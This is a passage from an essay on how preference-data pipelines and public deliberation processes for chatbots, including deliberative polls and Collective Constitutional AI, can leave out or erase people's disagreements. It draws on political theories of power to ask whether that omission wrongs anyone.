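Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite evidence that some crowdworkers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy. A developer who asks annotators for more personal details to check who is represented may therefore get less accurate answers.

A dataset that leaves out demographics but keeps a random ID for each annotator still has most of what the audit needs, because checking whether a person chooses consistently doesn't require knowing their age. Giving each annotator a new ID for every topic protects their privacy further, but then nobody can study how views on different topics are related.

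Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for sensitive survey questions, offers stronger protection. The developer reverses each label with a known probability, say 10%, before release, so no one can be certain from a single label what a person chose. A true religious share of 45% then appears as 46% (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1), and anyone can recover the true share by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8. The reversals increase the sample needed to detect a fall to 35% from about 190 labels to about 300. The protection weakens as one person's labels accumulate, because someone who appears to choose the religious reply 18 times out of 20 almost certainly prefers it.

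### Who chooses the conflicts

An auditor who picks the conflicts can largely decide the result. Testing only disputes in which conservatives lose ground will show a pipeline biased against conservatives, and a different selection could just as easily show the opposite bias. A safer procedure is to publish the threshold for inclusion, draw the conflicts at random from all the survey questions that meet it, register the list before the audit begins and report every result. The developer shouldn't see the list, because a company that knows the twenty planted conflicts can make sure its pipeline preserves those twenty.

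Random selection doesn't help with conflicts that the survey omits. National surveys cover religion and immigration because governments and academics have long cared about them. They rarely include questions about whether a chatbot should tell a lonely user to call a friend, or whether it may pretend to be someone's dead father. Movva and colleagues' method can find differences of this kind that nobody planned to look for, if some candidate responses differ on them.

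The auditor's list is a closed question, with the weakness that Schuman and Presser demonstrated. Pollsters often begin with open questions and build the list from the answers. An auditor could do the same by asking a random sample of people which chatbot replies they would object to, and why. Open questions also miss some views. Many people who valued thinking for themselves didn't say so until they saw it on a list.

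## Deliberative polling and other ways to set the agenda openly

Pollsters, like auditors, choose the questions, and many people answer them without having thought about the subject. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, gives people arguments to consider and time to think before they answer. Other methods let participants write the questions as well as answer them.

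### How a deliberative poll works

Researchers have run more than 150 deliberative polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* A poll on how chatbots should answer grieving users would have five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the population and survey it.
2. Participants receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal, which people on opposing sides have checked for balance.
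3. Over a weekend, participants discuss the proposals in small groups with trained moderators.
4. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the panel answers them in front of everyone.
5. Participants answer the original questions again.

In a poll on the future of Europe, Fishkin and Luskin also gave participants a questionnaire when they arrived, so changes in their answers during the preparation can be separated from changes during the event. The groups don't have to reach a verdict, so a participant nobody else agreed with can still give the same answers as before.

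Most of these features have a counterpart in a preference pipeline.

| Feature | What it protects | Counterpart in a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Views of people who would never sign up for labelling work | Recruiting some annotators from the general population |
| First survey | What people think before anyone tries to persuade them | Collecting labels before annotators read guidelines or other people's reasons |
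| Briefing that opponents have checked | The best case for each side | Having believers check the religious reply and secular people the secular one |
| Mixed small groups | Arguments that people don't hear from their friends | Showing annotators the reasons of someone who chose the other reply |
| Questions to experts | Doubts the organisers didn't foresee | A comment box, or a chance to write a better reply |
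| Individual final survey | Dissent within each group | Publishing individual labels |

Having opponents check the material may be the most useful step, because a few believers could spot a caricatured religious condolence in minutes, before any annotator judges it.

Deliberative polling does less about the list of questions. Participants can ask the experts anything, but both surveys contain only the organisers' proposals.

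### The polls on AI

The first of these polls to deal with AI chatbots took place in October 2023. Meta sponsored it, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began inside the British government, helped design and run it with the Stanford lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A control group of another 1,108 people answered both surveys without deliberating. The discussions took place by video on a platform that managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was uncivil.

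Some opinions changed much more than others after deliberation. The share of Americans who opposed letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user rose from 36% to 52%. Brazilians and Germans remained divided over letting chatbots personalise replies with data on people's online activity, with support falling from 70% to 65% among Brazilians and from 33% to 32% among Germans.

These samples are better than samples of a vendor's usual workers, but they still have nonresponse. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people to get 1,545 participants. A third of those interviewed were interested, and 39% of the people invited took part. Weighting by age, gender and education can't add the views of people who don't want to spend a weekend discussing AI with strangers. The control group had also expressed interest, so comparing participants with it doesn't reveal this bias.

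There have been at least four more such polls on AI:

- **October 2024.** Meta and the Stanford lab held a forum on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) gives its two guiding questions: how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences, and how agents and users should interact.
- **October 2025.** Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll of 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. It dealt with algorithms that make decisions about work, health care and housing.
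- **November 2025.** A forum on AI agents had 503 participants in the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve the final action.
- **November 2025.** Meta and the Stanford lab also asked 319 Americans about AI glasses, as Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports.

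The October 2025 poll took its proposals from a Colorado law on consumer protection and AI, so elected politicians had set the agenda. Companies had much more influence in the others. For the 2023 forum, Meta chose the four countries, and participants worked through 38 prepared proposals. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the forum on agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* describes its subject as difficult trade-offs in technology policy and product development. The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thinks companies shouldn't build agents at all could say so in discussion, but the questions were based on the assumption that companies should build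 them.

Advisory committees check the briefings for balance, and for the forum on agents they included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group for digital rights. Still, when the Stanford lab surveyed participants before and after Meta's forums on chatbots, agents and glasses, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national samples, by 1 to 12 percentage points. People may like AI more once they know more about it, but a briefing that slightly favoured the sponsor's products would produce the same pattern. A control group can't separate the two explanations because its members never read the briefing.

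### A constitution from the public's own statements

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let the public write the items. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements and can add their own. They wanted to produce a constitution, a list of principles that an AI annotator uses to pick the better of two responses during training.

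*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Everyone had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The sample included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background had submitted confused statements. A deliberative poll would have invited and briefed people who lacked that background.

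Polis sorts people into opinion groups by their voting patterns. It found two, with 708 and 386 members in the raw data, which still included some people whom the researchers later removed. To protect the smaller group, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed just over 85% support in each. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one would score 0.665 and fail, even though about 86% of all participants supported it. They chose the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

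This is a demanding test of consensus, so it filters out disagreement very effectively. The researchers had supplied 21 seed statements as examples and tagged eight as potentially controversial, which makes it possible to check how the filter treated disagreement. Only one of the eight, against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the final constitution. The other seven concerned non-Western perspectives, marginalised communities, historical injustice, free speech, the common good, individual liberty and democracy. Two of these directly contradicted each other, with one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers dropped both for lack of consensus between the groups.

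Disagreements also disappeared at other steps:

- **Moderation** reduced the 1,127 statements to 275. Most of the criteria were uncontroversial, such as removing duplicates and nonsense. But the moderators also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way to do so. People surely disagree about whether an AI system should report its users, and a technical objection doesn't settle that.
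- **Merging** turned the surviving statements into 75 principles. Ten statements about objectivity became four, for example, so the constitution no longer shows how many people had independently raised the subject. Participants never voted on the merged versions.
- **Training** used the same prompts as for Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* calls this likely a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not be relevant to any of those prompts. A principle that no prompt raises can't affect a single label.

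Huang and colleagues conclude that people mostly agree about how AI should behave. On their index of polarisation, where 0 means that everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25, or a vote of about 88 to 12 if nobody passes. But many of the statements were very general. A believer and an atheist can agree that the AI should be kind and respectful, then choose opposite condolences. The researchers acknowledge that agreement on a principle may hide disagreement about how to apply it.

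The trained model's behaviour fits this explanation. It did as well in mathematics and language as a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But its answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's principles on impartiality. People may want a chatbot to be neutral, but this neutrality means the model's answers carry little information about what divides them.

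*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the chosen principles still apply when people who rejected them use the model. The scoring rule was stricter than a majority vote because both groups had to agree, but it doesn't help a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. If 5% of each group objects to a statement on religious grounds, the statement still scores about 0.9.

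Other open processes also select for agreement. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, rank the public's statements by support across groups and use GPT-4 to turn the points of consensus into policy clauses. The core set in OpenAI's CoVal similarly includes only criteria that are compatible with each other. This is sensible if the aim is one document that everyone can accept.

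### Does discussion dissolve disagreement?

A deliberative poll might lose disagreement in another way, by talking people out of it. The main theoretical reply is that discussion can organise a disagreement without ending it. Three people might rank the options for how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot:

| Person | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Every reply, periodically, at sign-up | The same |
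| Ben | Periodically, at sign-up, every reply | The same |
| Cem | At sign-up, every reply, periodically | At sign-up, periodically, every reply |

Before the discussion, two of the three people prefer "every reply" to "periodically", two prefer "periodically" to "at sign-up", and two prefer "at sign-up" to "every reply". Each option loses to another by majority vote, so none is a stable winner. After the discussion, a majority prefers "periodically" to each of the alternatives, although the three people still have three different favourites.

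The options lie on a line from more reminders to fewer. A person's preferences are single-peaked on that line if they have a favourite point and like options less the further those options are from it on either side. Cem's first ranking breaks this pattern by putting the middle option last. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, and the number of people is odd, majority voting can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

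Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). Using data from deliberative polls, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common line, which in the example rises from two thirds to 100%. They found that this share generally rose after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

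This supports the claim that deliberation clarifies disagreement, but a briefing that presents an issue as a trade-off between privacy and convenience may itself create the common line along which participants rank the options. Someone whose objection has nothing to do with either may start ranking the options by privacy because everyone else does. The measure would then improve even though the rankings no longer showed that person's objection.

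The figures on AI glasses allow a more direct test. The last column gives the chance that two randomly chosen participants are on opposite sides, which is twice the product of the shares for and against.

| Proposal | Oppose | Support | Don't know or no answer | Two people on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses decide what to capture but ask permission | 29.4% → 32.9% | 41.3% → 46.0% | 14.9% → 4.4% | 24% → 30% |
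| Companies decide how people use them at work or school | 51.3% → 50.7% | 23.0% → 34.1% | 9.9% → 3.6% | 24% → 35% |
| The workplace or school decides | 20.6% → 8.5% | 62.7% → 80.4% | 6.7% → 1.7% | 26% → 14% |
| Glasses capture only what the user directs | 8.5% → 3.4% | 72.5% → 85.5% | 10.0% → 1.9% | 12% → 6% |

Across 22 proposals on what the glasses may capture and who should set the rules, the chance of disagreement rose on 14 and fell on eight. Deliberation revealed disagreement mainly by leading people who had no opinion to take a side. Among only those who took a side, the chance of disagreement fell on 14 proposals, rose on seven and stayed about the same on one, so people with positions more often moved closer together.

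Older polls don't show a consistent direction either. The Stanford lab's introduction to the method lists before-and-after results on 33 yes-or-no items from six polls, on subjects from Korean unification to policy toward the Roma in Bulgaria. Support moved closer to an even split on 16 items and further from it on 17. The lab selected these results, so they are only a rough guide.

### Polarisation and confident speakers

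The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups toward a more extreme version of what their members already thought. David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) with about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from the same city discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Members came to agree more with each other, and the two cities moved further apart. This effect would be bad for preference data because it would reduce dissent within each group and widen the difference between groups.

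Defenders of deliberative polling reply that it mixes people with different views, gives them balanced information and doesn't ask for a group decision, whereas the Colorado groups were like-minded and had to try to reach a decision together. The largest test, *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022) by Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn, examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. It found no regular or strong tendency for groups to become uniform or extreme, only a faint tendency toward uniformity and an equally faint one toward moderation. The sample is far larger than Colorado's, but Fishkin and Luskin have spent decades developing the method, so a similar study by outsiders would be valuable.

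Another objection is that confident people dominate. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that people with higher status speak more and that others take their arguments more seriously. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found experimental support in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012). Women who were outnumbered spoke much less than their share when the group decided by majority, but the gap disappeared when the group had to be unanimous.

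Luskin and colleagues also looked for domination and found that opinions did not regularly move toward those of socially advantaged participants. This is stronger evidence against Sanders's objection than against the one about confidence, because a persuasive speaker of any background can sway a group in either direction, and such effects would partly cancel out in the average. The Stanford platform's speaking queue can give participants an equal chance to talk, but it can't make them equally persuasive.

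### What a preference pipeline can borrow

Discussion is the hardest part to scale. The 2023 forum covered 38 proposals in a weekend. At that pace, discussing the 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment that at least ten people judged would take 68 weekends, and discussing 10,000 comparisons would take more than five years of weekends. It makes more sense to deliberate on a few dozen conflicts that recur across many prompts, or on the written instructions that annotators follow.

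Developers who do this should keep the results of both surveys. A chatbot's users won't have spent a weekend with a briefing, so the first survey is better evidence of how they will react to a reply. The second better shows which disagreements last once people have heard the other side.

Annotators could also label a pair of replies, read a short explanation from someone who chose the other reply, and label the pair again. This would take perhaps a minute. Including both labels in the dataset would show which choices are easy to change, though reading one paragraph is a weak substitute for arguing with someone in person.

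People can help set an agenda in a few minutes by suggesting issues and voting on them. PDIS, the Taiwanese government's digital innovation office, records that in a 2023 partnership with OpenAI, 1,000 Americans who answered a survey set the agenda for an online deliberative forum. The Collective Intelligence Project has since collected views from 1,103 people in 69 countries, who could also vote on each other's ideas, although it warns that the poll is not nationally representative.

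To find conflicts, a developer can use the same votes as Huang and colleagues but select the statements with the largest gap in support between groups, and those that split people evenly within a group, instead of the statements that both groups accept. The developer would then turn each statement into several prompts, with replies that people on both sides have checked. The votes from 2023 are public, so anyone can try this without a new survey. Each statement has at most about 140 votes on average, with around 50 from the smaller group, so a gap of less than about 17 points could be chance. The two contradictory statements about the common good and individual liberty, which the consensus rule removed, would be obvious candidates.

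## Whether leaving a disagreement out wrongs anyone

Whoever chooses the questions in a poll or a preference-data pipeline can keep a conflict from coming to a decision. Political scientists have argued since the early 1960s about whether this is a form of power and how anyone could prove it had happened.

### Two faces of power, and a third

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied who got their way in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. Different people prevailed on different subjects, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that people exercise power both by winning open disputes and by keeping other disputes from coming into the open.

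In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) define nondecision-making as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They take an example from a study of a small town, Springdale. Its school administrators had grievances but kept quiet because rural values dominated, the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote, and few professionals held leading posts. Since the administrators didn't raise their grievances, no vote was needed to defeat them.

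In a later book, Bachrach and Baratz list the points at which a demand for change can fail. People may never voice it, it may fail before it reaches the people who decide, or officials may defeat it while putting the decision into effect. A disagreement can be lost from preference data at similar points. The prompts may not cover it, annotators may never see a pair of replies that differ on it, or a majority vote may erase the split among annotators.

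In *Power*, first published in 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes objects that Bachrach and Baratz still look for people who have a grievance. He adds a third dimension of power, which shapes what people want so that they never form the grievance, perhaps because they can't imagine an alternative. For example, a believer who has only ever received secular condolences from chatbots might assume that's how machines talk.

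Lukes's idea of power doesn't require intent, so it fits suppressed disagreements well. But on his definition, A exercises power over B only by affecting B in a way contrary to B's interests. Losing a disagreement about metaphors probably harms nobody's interests, but if losing a disagreement means that models comfort believers less well, it might harm theirs.

### How to observe an issue that never arose

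Nelson Polsby, a defender of Dahl's approach, pointed out in 1963 that for every event, an infinity of other things did not happen. He thought it was reasonable for researchers to study outcomes that many residents wanted and didn't get, but inappropriate for outsiders to pick non-events that only the outsiders considered important.

Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, argued that the data needed to study nondecisions are hard or impossible to get, and that even the obtainable data support no sensible conclusion about who has power. If a theory of people's interests predicts that they will protest and they don't, either a lack of power kept them from protesting or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

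Wolfinger also complained that the concept of a nondecision had stretched to cover almost anything. In their study of Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz had counted even a business association's warm support for racial integration as a nondecision, a way of suppressing demands, because it helped divide middle-class Black residents from militant ones.

Lukes replied that the difficulty of proving an exercise of power doesn't show that none took place. An investigator needs a reason to believe that people would otherwise have acted differently, and a mechanism that stopped them. Lukes's model is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of two neighbouring, equally polluted Indiana cities with similar populations. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and Crenson argued that the company's reputation alone kept the issue from arising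 for years. When activists did raise it, company executives agreed that pollution was terrible but did nothing. East Chicago had several steel companies, but it also lacked Gary's strong party organisation, so the comparison can't isolate US Steel's effect. Crenson did find a similar pattern in interviews with political leaders from 51 cities.

A preference pipeline is much easier to study than Gary, because a developer can run the same stage twice on the same prompts and change one thing. Zhang, Milli and colleagues identified a mechanism by comparing sets of replies drawn independently with sets written together. Showing annotators both kinds of set would reveal whether people choose differently when they can. Developers can run the same test at later stages by planting items. Wolfinger's objection about unobtainable data therefore mostly fails for people inside the company, though it still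 applies to outsiders who have only the finished dataset.

A developer who reruns the pipeline still has to choose which of Polsby's infinite non-events to test. Rerunning it also only partly addresses Lukes's third dimension, because today's annotators may already have adjusted to current models. If they pick a secular reply over a religious one, the choice could reflect conviction or habit.

Lukes suggests watching what people do when they get a chance to escape their situation. In India, members of the lowest castes converted in large numbers to religions that proclaimed equality, which is evidence that they had not simply accepted the caste system. A developer could similarly give some users varied replies for a few weeks, then compare their choices with those of other users. A difference would be suggestive but not conclusive, because exposure to varied replies can create a new taste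 as well as bring out an existing one.

### An argument in four steps

Even if a developer can show that its pipeline suppressed a conflict, it doesn't follow that anyone has a complaint. The case that someone does can go like this:

1. Preference data shape how a widely used model treats people.
2. Those people have a claim that developers consider their serious conflicts over such treatment.
3. If no stage of the pipeline presents a conflict, developers can't consider it through preference data.
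4. So developers owe people at least a search for such conflicts.

Training experiments by Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed that preference data can shape models, at least when the candidate replies differ. The size of the effect in commercial models is unclear because they also learn from other sources. Users can override a default by asking for a prayer, but someone in grief may not think to ask for one. With billions of messages a week, even a small slant reaches many people.

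People's claim to have their views considered is easier to dispute. A baker doesn't owe a hearing to people who dislike rye bread, since they can shop elsewhere, and a developer could argue that people who dislike its chatbot can use another. One answer is that switching wouldn't help much, because all 21 models in the same researchers' survey leaned secular and self-expressive in English. Chatbots also advise people about health, family and money, where a slanted default can do more harm than a baker's choice of bread.

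The claim therefore depends on how much choice people have. If they could choose among models with clearly different outlooks, each developer would owe them less, just as a religious publisher may openly favour its own side. The claim also covers only serious conflicts, so leaving out a disagreement over lists and paragraphs wrongs nobody. Even in a serious conflict, people are entitled only to have their view considered, and a developer may still decide against it.

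The third step is nearly true by definition, but it concerns only preference data. Developers can also consider a conflict while writing a specification, legislators can settle it by law, and the public can discuss it in a consultation. These alternatives are better for some conflicts, because people can read a rule and object to it. If a developer has openly debated a conflict and given reasons for its decision, leaving the conflict out of the preference data wrongs no one.

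But these routes also have gaps. Specification writers can settle only the conflicts they think of, and users who expect a refusal may keep quiet, like Springdale's school administrators.

Wolfinger's account of Springdale offers developers a partial defence. The town also had a Community Club that pressed the village board. Once a measure had enough supporters, the board gave way because it feared rival candidates at the next election. Companies may likewise try to satisfy users before they leave, but this does little for groups too small to affect revenue, or for people who don't know what they want instead because they have never seen the alternative.

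### Views that deny other people's standing

Some of the survey answers behind PLURAL support the view that men should have more right to a job than women. A developer can give this view no weight in a model's behaviour without contradicting the argument. People's claim to be considered rests on the idea that everyone the model affects counts, and someone who holds that certain people count for less rejects that idea.

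It is harder to say which views fall into this category. Suppose a user asks for a wedding speech for two men, and some annotators prefer a reply that politely declines on religious grounds. They may see declining as a matter of doctrine, while others see it as a denial of equal standing. If a company's staff decide in private which views fall into the category, they can remove any view they find uncomfortable, which is the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described.

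Publishing each excluded position and the reason for excluding it makes this harder. The exclusion should also apply to positions rather than people, so that someone whose view about women's work is excluded still has a say about condolences.

A developer can still record an excluded view, just as pollsters can ask whether political violence is ever justified without endorsing violence. Without the record, the developer doesn't know how many people its rule overrides.

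Recording a disagreement has drawbacks, though. Annotators have to read the replies, other developers can train on a published dataset, and listing a position among the options may make it look respectable. A survey question can measure support for the worst views without anyone generating persuasive replies in their favour.

### How much searching is enough

Nobody could meet a duty to search for every possible disagreement. Polsby's standard suggests limiting the search to outcomes that many people want and don't get. The proposed audit does this with its 20% threshold, but that favours large groups. It would exclude a conflict that matters enormously to 1% of people, such as how a chatbot should advise a patient whose faith forbids blood transfusions. A developer could therefore also let small groups nominate conflicts if they can show that they have a lot at stake.

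Lukes argues that a drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its scientists didn't know of the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies, he says, did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. If we judge blame by the same standard, a developer isn't to blame for missing a conflict that nobody could have foreseen. But national surveys have covered conflicts over religion and gender for decades, and testing twenty of them would cost a large developer little compared with what it pays for labels. A university group that releases a small dataset owes less, perhaps only a statement of what it didn't check.

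A developer can leave a disagreement out of its preference data without wronging anyone. The case that it has wronged people is strongest when the disagreement is serious, those people have few alternatives, no other process has considered the disagreement, and an affordable search would have found it. Someone who sees chatbots as ordinary consumer products will still reject this argument, because they will reject the claim that people are owed consideration.

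### Dissent as evidence of error

Even a developer who rejects that claim has a reason to record disagreement, because the dissenters may be right. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) develop this reason in detail in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. They call it "perspectival homogenization" when some part of an AI system's development excludes or weakens relevant disagreement.

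In one of Fazelpour and Fleisher's examples, an evaluator sees a subtle privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues see nothing wrong. If they all work separately and the majority decides, the developer discards her warning as an outlier. This disagreement is not a matter of taste, and Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement is just as informative in tasks with objective answers, such as labelling clinical data.

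They draw on four lines of research:

- People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and are less likely to make the same mistakes.
- According to standpoint theory, people who have jointly reflected on and resisted a form of oppression can often recognise it better than others can.
- People who disagree have to give reasons, and they look harder for flaws in each other's.
- The existence of disagreement is evidence about how far to trust a conclusion.

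Simple arithmetic illustrates the last of these. Suppose five annotators choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and each annotator is independently right 70% of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the majority's answer is correct with these probabilities:

| Vote | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% |
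| Unknown, because the dataset records only the winner | 84% |

Someone who sees only the winner will trust the closest votes too much and the unanimous ones too little.

Most preference data can offer little beyond this last benefit, because annotators usually work alone and can't pool what they know or answer each other's arguments. Fazelpour and Fleisher say that neither a more diverse group nor a better aggregation rule can make up for this, and they recommend at least collecting people's reasons and letting others see them. They also warn that hiring members of a marginalised group doesn't guarantee that any of them will bring the group's standpoint, and they suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups. That could bring in expertise, but advocacy groups have their own agendas and may not speak for their quieter members.

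The definition of perspectival homogenization also covers only "relevant" disagreement, so a developer has to judge which disagreements matter before it can tell whether its pipeline has suppressed one. Fazelpour and Fleisher offer guidance, for example that diversity helps most with complex or uncertain tasks, but Polsby's question of who decides is still open.

### Does ethics need right answers?

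The reasons to record a disagreement are procedural (people have a claim to be heard) and epistemic (the developer might learn something). A developer who has heard every argument for religious condolences may have little to learn from another believer, but could still owe that believer consideration. The evaluator's warning about privacy deserves attention because it may be correct, whether or not she has a claim to be heard.

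Disagreement is evidence of error only if the question has a right answer. Suppose people disagree about whether an AI should speak of God to a grieving stranger. If there is a right answer, disagreement among thoughtful people is a reason for the developer to be less confident. If there isn't, a three-to-two vote shows only that people want different things, and the percentages in the table don't apply.

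Part of the epistemic reason still applies even then. A developer can be wrong about how many believers want a religious reply or whether a secular one comforts them, and dissenters can expose those mistakes. They can also point out contradictions in the developer's rules.

The procedural reason applies whether or not the dispute has a right answer. Friends can choose a restaurant fairly without believing that there is a correct restaurant. The reason also applies if the developer happens to be right, just as a court should hear a guilty defendant. But it rests on the ethical claim that people are owed a hearing. Someone who thinks that no ethical claim is true can adopt this one as a commitment, but can't say that a developer who rejects it is mistaken.

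### Whether preferences are the right input

Other critics doubt that developers should base alignment on preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) describe a "preferentist" approach, on which a system should maximise the satisfaction of the preferences of the person it is aligned with, or of the combined preferences if it is aligned with many people. They reject the assumption that nothing deeper explains or justifies preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods, even pluralist ones, treat preferences and the unexamined values behind them as uniform and unchanging.

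If these critics are right, a developer could recover every lost disagreement about condolences and still know little about what people value. Someone may choose the secular reply because it is shorter, or because nothing else has ever seemed possible. The philosopher Jon Elster calls the second kind of preference adaptive, and it is close to what worried Lukes. Asking annotators for their reasons helps identify the first kind more than the second, because people may not know they have adapted.

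The criticism doesn't excuse developers who keep training on preference data, since the four-step argument assumes only that the data affect people, not that preferences are the right thing to collect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to the systems' social roles and negotiated by the people concerned. A developer who did this would still have to find out which conflicts the negotiators had missed, and check again every few years, because people may want different things from chatbots as they get used to them.
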